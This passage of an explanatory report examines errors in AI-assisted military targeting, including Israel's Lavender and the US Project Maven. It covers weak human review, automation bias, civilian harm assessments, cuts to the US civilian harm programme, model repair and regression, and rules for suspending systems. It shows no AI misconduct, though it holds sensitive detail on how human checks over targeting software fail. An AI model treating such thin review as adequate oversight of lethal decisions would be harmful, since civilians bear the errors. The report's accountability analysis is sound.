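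The reviewers may also have missed errors. If they relied on mostly the same surveillance data as Lavender, a misleading phone record could have led both to the same mistake. If they recognised only two in every three wrong names, a measured error rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 15%, or about 5,550 names. Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, was trained on a set of suspected militants and a much larger population whose status nobody had confirmed. Such data contains no list of known civilians that engineers could use to count false positives.

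The result of the check also depended on who counted as a militant. As the sources described it, the check was for affiliation with Hamas, which also runs ministries and employs civilians. One source said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A reviewer who used an equally loose definition would have marked some civilians as correctly identified militants.

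Outsiders can roughly test the 90% figure using the Guardian's report. US and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at about 25,000 to 30,000 people. If 90% of the 37,000 names were right, the list contained 33,300 genuine operatives, more than the estimated size of the wing. Islamic Jihad members on the list might account for the difference, or the estimates might have been too low, but the difference is also consistent with the system having marked too many people.

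A correct name did not guarantee that the strike would hit that person. A senior officer told Abraham that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a marked man had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else, and the army then bombed that person at home. Checking only the names could miss this kind of error.

### Can operators catch the errors?

Operators can challenge a recommendation only if they have enough time, access to the underlying evidence, and the authority to say no without being penalized. Devitt argues that people who cannot critically engage with an AI system's outputs are not informed enough to be responsible for the decision, even if they formally approve it. Even operators who can challenge a recommendation may miss an error that the information on the screen does not reveal.

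Abraham reports that the only human check on junior suspects before an attack on their homes was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, sometimes only listening to a voice. This check could reveal that a phone had passed to a wife or sister, but not that Lavender had wrongly marked a man, and the sources said that no other mechanism existed to detect that error.

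Experiments suggest that the problem goes beyond one army. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be fully reliable contradicted it.

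A follow-up study in 2000 tested whether a second person would help. Two-person crews followed the aid's wrong advice, and overlooked problems it had missed, as often as people working alone. A military force that only adds a second approver may therefore gain little. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing what the aid had missed.

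Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a task closer to targeting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-trust, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and how the researchers described the aid also mattered. A short course that leaves operators familiar with AI but unable to judge its limits might therefore do harm.

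None of these participants was a trained targeting officer deciding on a real attack. Training might make officers more careful than students, while fatigue, fear and pressure from superiors might make them less careful. The experiments show that people often defer to a machine even when they can plainly see contrary evidence, but a commander cannot use them to predict what share of errors a particular team will catch.

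### The speed of review

By the reported figures for Lavender, one person spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names could approve them all in about 206 hours. A thorough check of half an hour per name would take 18,500 hours, or more than four and a half weeks for 100 analysts working 40 hours a week. Checking a random sample of 300 names that thoroughly would take only 150 hours and would be enough to estimate the error rate, but the other 36,700 names would remain unexamined.

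On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two research institutes. Several are from organisations that campaign on the subject, and the warning was a judgement about risk that did not measure how often reviewers fail. A July article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, had made a similar argument and added that a faster pace leaves less time to assess civilian casualties, which would make errors harder to discover afterwards as well as beforehand.

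*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, recommends protecting the human check with a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The rule would include waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. It might stop an operator from approving by reflex. But if Abraham's sources are right, officers who had 20 seconds still added nothing, because they had no evidence to examine.

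The other proposal, a bill that three members of the House introduced on 17 July 2026, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) would limit this duty to the first five years after enactment. A second source could catch a mistake that a second reviewer of the same screen would miss. It helps much less if the two sources share an origin, as when an analyst checks a building's label against an old database that the software also used.

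### Damage assessment and reports after the event

After a strike, staff carry out a battle damage assessment using drone or satellite images, intercepted calls or reports from the ground. They usually do this to decide whether to attack again, so they concentrate on whether the munition hit and what it destroyed. An image of a collapsed house can confirm both without showing who was inside. To detect a wrong identification, staff also have to check who or what the target was and look for evidence that could disprove the original identification.

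Abraham reported that the Israeli army dropped the usual assessment for junior suspects to save time, so officers did not know whether the marked man had died. If that is true, the army gave up one of its few chances to check Lavender against events. The law judges a commander by the information available before a strike, as the IDF's reply points out, but a force that wants to find its system's errors has to look at the results as well. (Estimating how many people died is a separate task with its own methods.)

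Incident reports depend on someone noticing that something went wrong. Under a useful scheme, staff know what to report, are not punished for honest mistakes, and send their reports to people who can compare them across units. Reports of near misses are especially valuable because nobody has died and the object is often still there to identify. If five units each reject the model's proposal to strike the same kind of water tanker, no single report looks alarming, but together the reports point to a fault in the model.

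Such a scheme misses every error that the force recorded as a success. The IDF stated that "exceptional incidents" undergo thorough examination, but a strike that destroys the wrong house as planned may not look exceptional to anyone in the military. Staff may also misidentify the cause of an error. Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that armed forces tend to attribute civilian deaths to accidents or a few bad soldiers, even though rules, procedures and training make many of these deaths predictable.

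Sharing reports between states is harder still. Participants in a workshop run by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, proposed incident sharing as one of several ways to build trust between states. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), which reports on the workshop, acknowledges that states often resist agreements that would reveal too much about their capabilities. A report that explains how a detector failed would also help an enemy to make it fail again. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, has an entry on Lavender, but the entry consists of press articles and exists only because insiders talked to a journalist.

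Survivors, local officials, journalists and human rights groups can find errors that the armed force has missed or does not want to find. They may know things that no sensor recorded, such as who lived in a house. They need safe access to the site or to witnesses, and a military office that will accept and investigate their reports. Where communications are down or everyone in a building has died, a report may never arrive.

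Outsiders also occasionally find faults in the data. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website, apparently published by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. The group could not confirm how the military used the data. If planners used it to estimate how many civilians were in a block, their estimates could have been badly wrong, because so many people had fled from one part of Gaza to another.

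Outsiders can often document a death but cannot tell whether software contributed to it. Human Rights Watch studied tools used by the Israeli military but could not establish when or where it had used them. To trace the cause, someone with access to the logs has to match the reported time and place to a particular strike, then recover the data, model output and approval behind that strike. If a military did not keep those records, investigators may be able to establish that it hit the wrong house but not why.

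## How is the harm from an error assessed?

Armed forces assess harm at two points. Before they use a system, engineers and planners estimate how much damage it might do and how likely that is, which helps officials decide whether to field a weapon or order an attack. After a strike that may have gone wrong, investigators try to establish whether it killed or injured civilians, and how many. Their findings largely determine whether anyone will correct the error, because a force that concludes it harmed no civilians sees nothing to correct.

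### Estimates before use

American engineers rate the dangers of a new system with a risk matrix, which combines the severity of a possible accident with its probability. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, sets out the standard version. An accident is "catastrophic" if it could kill or permanently disable someone, do irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. "Improbable" generally means less than one chance in a million.

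| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

An official with the right authority must accept the remaining risk before the system endangers anyone, and must do so again if the risk turns out to be greater than expected. A U.S. Air Force (2026) supplement dated 1 May still builds on the standard.

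The matrix suits a faulty ejection seat better than a targeting system. It puts an accident that kills one person in the same category as one that kills a hundred. It also deals with "mishaps", which the standard defines as unintentional harm. When a crew bombs a house because software wrongly linked it to a militant, the strike is intentional but the deaths of the family inside are not, so engineers could reasonably disagree about whether this is a mishap.

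The standard accepts that nobody can calculate a software function's probability of failure from historical data, so engineers instead combine severity with the degree of control that the software has. If autonomous software could cause a death, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. For software that supplies information for critical decisions, they can skip the code analysis, provided that several independent safeguards would catch a fault. A decision-support system whose only safeguard was a 20-second review, as Abraham's sources described for Lavender, would not meet that condition.

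Before an individual attack, planners separately estimate how many civilians near the target the chosen munition would probably kill or injure. During the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, US commanders used a numerical limit called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Defense Daily reports that commanders had to ask a higher authority if a strike was likely to kill more people than the limit allowed, and that the Pentagon removed the value from its doctrine in 2018.

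An estimate of civilian deaths assumes that the target has been correctly identified. If software has wrongly labelled a farmer as a fighter and he is alone in a field, the estimate will be zero.

### From a report to a finding

The main American rules for assessing harm after an attack are in the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), known as Instruction 3000.17. On paper, a civilian harm assessment goes through four steps:

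1. Someone reports possible harm. This can be a soldier, a survivor, a journalist, an aid organisation or any other member of the public, and each regional command must offer a public way to submit reports, including one online. If the information indicates that a US operation may have killed or injured civilians, the command must promptly open an assessment or a formal investigation. For damage to property alone, each commander sets the criteria.
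2. Staff collect evidence. They use the military's own records of the operation and must also consider information from outside, including public sources.
3. They decide whether the operation "more likely than not" harmed civilians. The instruction says this does not require imagery. If there is reason to believe that the operation harmed civilians, and no stronger reason to believe that it did not, the report meets the standard.
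4. The command issues a finding. If it accepts the report, it should state as far as practicable how many people were killed or injured and how it happened.

Suppose two neighbours independently describe a death, the strike log confirms an attack at that place and time, and the drone footage shows only smoke. Under this standard, the command should accept the report.

The process has weaknesses that the standard of proof does not remove. The command whose forces carried out the strike also judges the claim. The instruction creates no enforceable legal rights, so a claimant cannot use it to challenge a rejection in court. A finding of harm does not mean that anyone broke the law, which makes it easier for a command to admit a death but leaves open whether anyone was at fault.

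An assessment may cover a single strike or a long series of operations. Assessing a series together saves time in a fast campaign, but it may establish that a week of bombing killed 40 civilians without showing which AI recommendation was wrong.

### The Barisha strike

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi at Barisha in Syria. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm worker named Barakat home from an olive press when helicopters attacked their vehicle. The friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. Barakat lost his right arm and partly lost the use of his left hand.

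The software was part of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses computer vision to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage and other imagery. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the British monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) reports that most US surveillance was trained on the compound when Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack. Shabibi's account of Maven's role comes from a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

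The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by NPR, but never released the results.

On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and engineers scoring its detections would record a success. If Barakat's account is right, the error was treating the vehicle as a threat, and the published accounts do not explain why the commander did so. The detection still contributed to the harm, since the helicopters might never have attacked a vehicle that nobody had noticed. To understand the case, an investigator would need the logs behind the commander's decision. Barakat could not have asked for them, because Maven's part in the raid became public only seven years later.

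In February 2024, the US bombed targets in Iraq, and the chief technology officer of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, said that Maven had helped to identify them. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that the military found later that year that two civilian deaths were "more likely than not". A review released the following summer admitted one civilian casualty, according to Airwars, which identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. This admission does not show that Maven made an error, because a bystander can die in a strike on a correctly identified target.

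### Why military and outside counts differ

Outside monitors usually count more civilian deaths than the military does. In the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the US-led coalition acknowledged killing 1,417 civilians, while Airwars estimated at least 8,300. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command maintained that more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia had caused two civilian casualties, although the command's internal documents listed allegations of at least 18 killed or wounded in the first half of 2019.

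In the 2025 American campaign against the Houthi movement in Yemen, much of the gap between the Pentagon's count of civilian deaths and Airwars' count comes from incidents that the Pentagon had not accepted. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) compares its own records with the Pentagon's annual report to Congress. The Pentagon accepted 153 deaths in three incidents: 5 at a home in Sanaa, 80 at the port of Ras Isa and 68 at a detention centre. Airwars had initially counted three or four deaths at the home and at least 84 at the port, so the two counts nearly agreed for those incidents. But Airwars counted at least 224 deaths in at least 30 incidents overall. The Pentagon may still accept some of the remaining incidents, since Responsible Statecraft reports that 15 Yemen assessments were still pending.

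Airwars had referred all three accepted incidents to the military. Outside reports can evidently change the official count when someone investigates them.

Militaries and outside monitors such as Airwars also work from different evidence. Military staff have strike logs, aerial footage and secret intelligence, but may never speak to a witness. According to its *Methodology*, Airwars tracks and assesses public claims of casualties and checks them against official military statements. It can learn the names of the dead from relatives, but it cannot see the military's footage. Its count may be too low where few people can report a death, or too high where local sources describe a fighter as a civilian.

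Disputes over who was a civilian can also affect the military's figures. The Intercept (2019) described a case in Somalia in which Africa Command classed a dead person as a terrorist without explaining why, even though the command had apparently not linked that person to the armed group al-Shabaab.

The gap between official and alleged civilian casualties varies too much, even within one war, to be corrected by multiplying the official figure by a constant. Airwars found that the US had conceded over a third of the alleged civilian casualties in the battle of Mosul, but only 3% of even the most conservative estimate for the battle of Deir Ezzor.

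### Did Maven increase civilian deaths in Somalia?

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's analysis of civilian deaths before and after the US introduced Maven in Somalia. Manson's book dates Maven's arrival at the Baledogle airbase to December 2017, so the analysis compared Airwars' records for the two years before that date with those for the two years after. The figures below come from a summary of the article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike and the changes, which are calculated from the summary's figures.

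| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | × 2.4 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | × 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | × 1.3 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | |

Most of the increase in deaths is associated with the larger number of strikes. If the average strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, roughly 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more deaths per strike.

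The rise in the share of harmful strikes could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31, which gives shares of 14% and 20%. The 95% margin of error for the difference between two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, from *n*₁ and *n*₂ strikes, is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂).

Here it is about 11 percentage points, while the difference is only 6, so the figures are consistent with either a large rise or a small fall in the danger of each strike.

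#### Can the analysis isolate the effect of AI?

Several other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more widely. Each of these changes could have increased the number of strikes, the deaths per strike, or both.

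According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The change in who collected the reports came halfway through the period after Maven's arrival, and it might have affected how many deaths the records include.

Researchers could partly separate the effect of the new rules from that of the new software by splitting the earlier period. From March to December 2017 the looser rules applied but Maven was not yet in use, so those months are a fairer baseline than the full two years. However, they would contain few strikes, so chance would affect the comparison even more.

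If the war intensified for reasons unrelated to AI, analysts should adjust for the number of strikes before blaming AI. But Maven is meant partly to find more targets and speed up attacks. If it caused some of the additional strikes, comparing only deaths per strike will leave out the main way it did harm. After the 2024 strikes in Iraq, Central Command's technology officer said there had "certainly" been more opportunities to target.

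More recent events in Somalia show how much the rules matter. *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that the US carried out 124 strikes there in 2025, a record at the time, after Trump again lifted restrictions. Maven had reached the country more than seven years earlier.

To study this convincingly, researchers would need to know which strikes relied on Maven and compare them with strikes that did not, under the same rules and in similar places. That information is classified. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed and that the available data cannot establish AI's role. The analysis gives reason to doubt that Maven made strikes in Somalia visibly safer, but it cannot show that Maven made them more dangerous.

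#### The case that AI reduces harm

Asked about the findings, a spokesperson for Palantir, which builds the current Maven software, said its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the published reply contains no figures. Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced harm, but secrecy would hide such a reduction, just as it prevents critics from proving an increase. If the rules had loosened without Maven, more civilians might have died.

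AI could help armed forces avoid some targeting errors. People made terrible mistakes without it. In September 2016, more than a year before Maven came into use, a US strike in Somalia killed up to 22 friendly troops. Software can watch more footage than analysts can, and it does not get tired. A force could use it to look for children near a target or notice that families have moved into a former barracks. Instruction 3000.17 directs the Pentagon to acquire sensors that better show where civilians are, and weapons that reduce the risk to them.

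Old results are also weak evidence of how current software performs. By Manson's account, the first Maven models were less than 30% accurate at detecting objects in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. Later models may be far better, but whether they save civilians depends on how the force uses the improvement.

### A lower error rate can mean more errors

Suppose an armed force makes 1,000 strikes and hits the wrong target in 3% of them. It then adopts an AI system that cuts the error rate to 2% but produces targets so quickly that the force makes 3,000 strikes in the same period. The number of strikes on wrong targets rises from 30 to 60.

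| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Error rate | 3% | 2% |
| Wrongful strikes | 30 | 60 |
| Correct strikes | 970 | 2,940 |

If a force's error rate falls from 3% to 2% but it carries out three times as many strikes, the number of wrongful strikes doubles. That number falls only if strikes increase by a smaller factor than the error rate shrinks. With a drop from 3% to 2%, the force could carry out up to 1.5 times as many strikes without causing more wrongful ones. To triple its strikes without causing more, it would need an error rate of 1% or less.

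A defender of the system can point out that correct strikes have tripled too. If the additional 1,970 correct strikes end the war sooner, they could save more civilians than the additional 30 errors kill. If the force would have made 3,000 strikes anyway, the system prevented 30 wrongful ones, because the old method would have caused 90. Whether the system reduced harm overall therefore depends on whether it led to the extra strikes and what they achieved.

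*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war on Iran and 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) says that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes. Nobody has published an error rate, but even a 1% rate across 13,000 targets would mean 130 errors. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that forces mainly use such systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. The war had produced no conclusive outcome nearly nine months after it began, which weakens the argument, at least in this case, that more strikes mean a shorter war.

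### Which costs to count

Civilian deaths are the most obvious cost of an error, but a full assessment would include several others:

- Harm to civilians goes beyond the deaths. It includes injuries, lost homes and the loss of services such as water and electricity.
- A force can lose its own people, either to friendly fire or to a threat that its system missed.
- An error can widen a conflict. If an air-defence system mistakes another country's airliner or patrol aircraft for an attacker, that country may retaliate before anyone establishes that it was an accident.
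- Wrongful strikes cost a force support. CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large Scale Combat Operations* (2024), written for the Pentagon, argues that reducing civilian harm leaves adversaries with less material for their information campaigns.
- Rejecting or delaying a better system also does harm, if the force goes on fighting with a method that makes more mistakes.

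These harms have no common unit. The risk matrix avoids the problem by giving a death and a $10 million loss the same severity, which may work for an engineer deciding which hazard to fix first. But a government deciding whether to use a targeting system has to say openly how many additional civilian deaths it would accept to protect its own soldiers.

A force also knows its own losses within hours but may never learn of the civilians it killed. Unless someone looks for the civilian deaths, the comparison will favour whatever protects the force.

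### The US civilian harm programme

The United States began to build such an effort in January 2022, when the Department of Defense sent its senior leaders a memo, *Improving Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2022), that called protecting civilians "a strategic and a moral imperative". The department issued an action plan that August and Instruction 3000.17 in December 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's *The New U.S. Department of Defense Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023).

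The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* created specialised staff for each stage of an operation. Civilian environment teams would help commanders understand who lived in an area. Red teams would question whether a target had been correctly identified before an attack. Assessment cells would examine reports of harm afterwards, and a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would analyse the findings and train others. By October 2024, the Pentagon had filled nearly all of the programme's 166 posts, according to CIVIC (2024), a group that works to protect civilians in conflict.

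*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reported that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials who had worked on or near the programme told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. Nobody can test this claim directly.

*Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the Pentagon's Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to 9 during 2025, and Central Command's civilian harm team from 10 to 1. The Pentagon also stopped developing a database of incidents, which could have helped analysts spot errors that recurred in different places. The centre's remaining staff were not allowed to investigate the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people.

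The rules remained in place after most of the people who applied them were gone. In July 2026, the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* web page still listed the instruction and the action plan, and the annual report that accepted the Yemen deaths came out in August. But Southern Command, which has directed strikes on boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific, had no infrastructure for handling reports of civilian casualties, according to its reply when Airwars tried to submit evidence of them.

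Africa Command stopped publishing its casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. It carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia between 1 January and 1 December 2026 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*). If the official count of civilian deaths falls while these assessments remain unpublished, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the strikes became more accurate or the military stopped looking for civilian casualties.

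## What corrective steps can follow an error?

An armed force does not need to finish a civilian harm assessment before it starts to correct an error. Suppose a decision-support system labels a water tanker as a missile launcher, an analyst approves the label, and the strike kills the driver. The force could then take nine steps, the first within minutes and the last over several months:

1. Stop or disengage. Operators call off other attacks that rest on the same kind of label. For weapons, the Department of Defense requires controls with clear procedures for switching functions off, and its AI principles call for the ability to deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.
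2. Preserve the evidence. Technicians copy the logs, the footage and the exact version of the model before an update or a routine deletion destroys them.
3. Warn other users. Units elsewhere may have targets from the same model on their lists, so they need to know what kind of mistake to look for. This can be a large task: Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that figure from a Pentagon official.
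4. Restrict the domain of use. Commanders might, for instance, stop acting on the system's proposals for lorries until engineers know more.
5. Find the cause. Investigators run the stored footage through the stored model. If they get the same label, they change one thing at a time, such as the camera angle, to learn what produced it. They also ask why the analyst agreed.
6. Repair whatever caused the error, which may be the model, a database or a procedure.
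7. Re-test the repaired system, including on tasks that it used to do well.
8. Re-approve it. Directive 3000.09 demands new senior approval only if a change takes an autonomous weapon outside what officials approved before, so a narrow repair may not need any.
9. Follow up. Staff check whether the error has come back, add the case to the permanent tests, and tell the people harmed what they found.

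The order of corrective steps matters most at the beginning. If engineers replace a failed model without saving a copy, investigators may never learn why it failed.

A restriction can take effect quickly because it may need no engineering. Some weapons can operate fully autonomously, but forces field them as semi-autonomous purely because of policy, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). One example is the Altius drone from the American company Anduril, whose chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. After an error in an autonomous mode, a commander could likewise order crews to approve every strike, though another order could lift that restriction just as quickly.

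### Matching the repair to the cause

Retraining the model corrects only some errors. The six sources of error described earlier call for different repairs:

| Cause | Repair | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stale or wrong data | Correct the entry and every list that copied it; set expiry dates | Sample other entries of the same age |
| Misclassification | Retrain the model, or stop using it for that type of object | Run old and new tests on the new version |
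| Use outside the domain of use | Block or forbid such use, or test the system there | Compare the logs with the approved conditions |
| Operator over-trust | Give analysts more time and access to the evidence | Plant known errors and count how many analysts catch |
| Enemy deception | Add a sensor of a different kind | Have a red team try new tricks |
| Interaction between systems | Pass on the uncertainty along with each result | Test the systems together |

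If outdated intelligence caused the Minab school strike, as press reports say, someone needed to correct the record, because retraining would not have taken the school off the target list. In the tanker case, a better model would not help much if analysts kept approving its proposals in 15 seconds, because they would also approve its remaining mistakes.

A force may also be unable to repair a model by itself, because the supplier holds the training data or the right to change the software. *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a checklist in the Pentagon's responsible-AI toolkit, includes questions about whether buyers have agreed with the supplier who is responsible if the system goes wrong in use, and whether they have budgeted for retraining, routine audits and adding lessons to a store of past incidents. These are good questions to ask before signing a contract,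 because the buyer has less leverage afterwards.

### Why a model is harder to repair than ordinary software

When a conventional program mislabels a vehicle, a programmer can usually find the faulty rule, rewrite it, and work out which other parts of the program depend on it and need retesting. A trained model has only numerical weights, and retraining may change all of them. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) explains that the usual tools for choosing which tests to repeat do not directly apply, because they rely on edits to the source code and retraining leaves none that they can detect.

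Engineers call a new failure that an update introduces a regression. *RiskBlend* (2026), which proposes a way to find such failures early, distinguishes them from mere disagreement between two versions. If *x* is a test image and *y* its correct label, a regression occurs when

old model(*x*) = *y*, but new model(*x*) ≠ *y*.

Retraining a model can cause regressions even when its design and training data stay the same. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If the disagreements split evenly, replacing one model with the other would introduce errors on about 5% of the images and correct errors on another 5%.

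Deliberate repairs have a mixed record. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 methods on standard collections of images. Some methods retrained the whole model on extra or selected examples, while others altered single layers or individual artificial neurons. A method fixed more than 5% of the faults without lowering overall accuracy in only 11 of 63 cases. One method, Editable Training, fixed 36.49% of faults but introduced new ones at a rate of 12.39%. At those rates, a model that labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly would have about 36 mistakes corrected and more than 100 new ones introduced.

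The methods also worked less well on larger models. One of them fixed over 70% of the faults in a small network that reads handwritten digits, but under 3% in a larger one that classifies photographs. None of the tests involved military systems, and an armed force with plenty of fresh images of tankers might do better. *CapTrack* (2026) found a similar problem in language models, which armed forces now use to process intelligence: further training makes them lose earlier abilities, with the largest effects on their robustness and default behaviour.

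Engineers can reduce regressions. Yan and colleagues penalized the new model during training for departing from the old one, with extra weight on images that the old one had labelled correctly. The share of images that the old model labelled correctly but the new one got wrong fell from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the overall error rate hardly changed. You and colleagues found that combining the outputs of the old and repaired models also limited regressions. Neither technique eliminates them, so someone still has to rerun the old tests.

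### Comparing versions test by test

A retrained system can score better overall and still make dangerous errors that the old version didn't. Suppose that 40 of the 99 false alarms the earlier module raised among 9,900 civilian vehicles were for water tankers. Engineers retrain the module, and the new version gets all 40 right but flags 25 ambulances that the old version had correctly ignored. The total falls from 99 to 84, so a rule that accepts any update with fewer false alarms would let the new version into service.

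Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, found the same thing in practice, although they changed the test software and not the model. They ran 506 tests in which a video model had to tell a physically possible scene from an impossible one, each under four settings. One change to how the software scored the answers raised the reported accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Yet the results of 214 tests changed, 114 for the worse and 100 for the better, and the number of tests judged correctly fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy rose only because more tests ended in a tie, which the calculation left out.

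A force that repairs a targeting model should test the old and new versions with the same software, rerunning the old version if the software has changed. It should list every test that the old version passed and the new one fails, and reject an update that puts protected objects such as ambulances at greater risk, even if the total score improves. Retesting the model on the one image that caused the fatal strike proves very little, because the model may have memorised that image. By the rule of three, the model would need to label about 300 varied new images of tankers without an error to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate for tankers is below 1%.

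Directive 3000.09 requires rapid reprogramming so that engineers can correct unintended behaviour soon after it appears in operations, but careful re-testing takes time. In experiments by You and colleagues, repairs took from seconds to more than a week of computing, not counting re-testing. A commander who needs the system tomorrow may have to accept using it in a narrower range of conditions until the tests are finished.

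### Who can order a suspension?

People at several levels could take a system out of use, each with a different view of the problem:

| Who | What they can stop | A suitable trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | One attack or one weapon | The target looks wrong, or the weapon behaves unexpectedly |
| Local commander | One use of the system in the area | A credible report of a wrongful strike, or repeated proposals of the same wrong kind |
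| Office that manages the software | One model version everywhere | The same fault in several units, or a failed re-test |
| Officials who approved the weapon | The whole type of weapon | Evidence that it does not perform as they were told |
| Legislature | Money or legal authority | A pattern of harm that the force has not corrected |

Operators can respond to an error fastest, but they see only their own screens. The office that manages the software can see a pattern across units, but its staff may be reluctant to stop a product they are responsible for delivering.

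The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that people can switch off, but it does not oblige anyone to suspend a weapon after it has killed civilians. The law of war also has no express rule about withdrawing a system. Its duty to call off an attack covers only the individual attack. The ICRC, however, has recommended re-testing or suspending AI systems when concerns arise about their reliability, safety or legality.

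A force can suspend a model before its errors kill anyone. Suppose the force re-checks a random 300 of the model's proposals each week and tolerates an error rate of 2%, or six wrong proposals on average. It suspends the model whenever reviewers find 12 or more. At the tolerated rate, chance alone would cause a suspension in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the true error rate doubled to 4%, reviewers would find at least 12 in slightly more than half of weeks, so the force would have about a four in five chance of noticing within two weeks. A lower limit would catch the change sooner but cause more needless suspensions. The method fails if reviewers cannot tell which proposals are wrong, which is often a problem in wartime.

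### The proposal for a civilian stop rule

In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a July 2026 article for Foreign Policy In Focus, Brian Hudson proposes that Congress make suspension of an AI system automatic when there is "credible evidence of grave civilian harm." The force would temporarily stop using the system in comparable missions, an independent body would review the data and the approval process, and the public would get an explanation of the system's role. The rule would not treat every civilian death as proof of a crime.

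Hudson compares this rule to an "error budget" in software engineering, under which a team stops releasing new features once a service has failed more often than agreed. The comparison is loose, because the service keeps running under an error budget, whereas Hudson's rule would halt use of the system.

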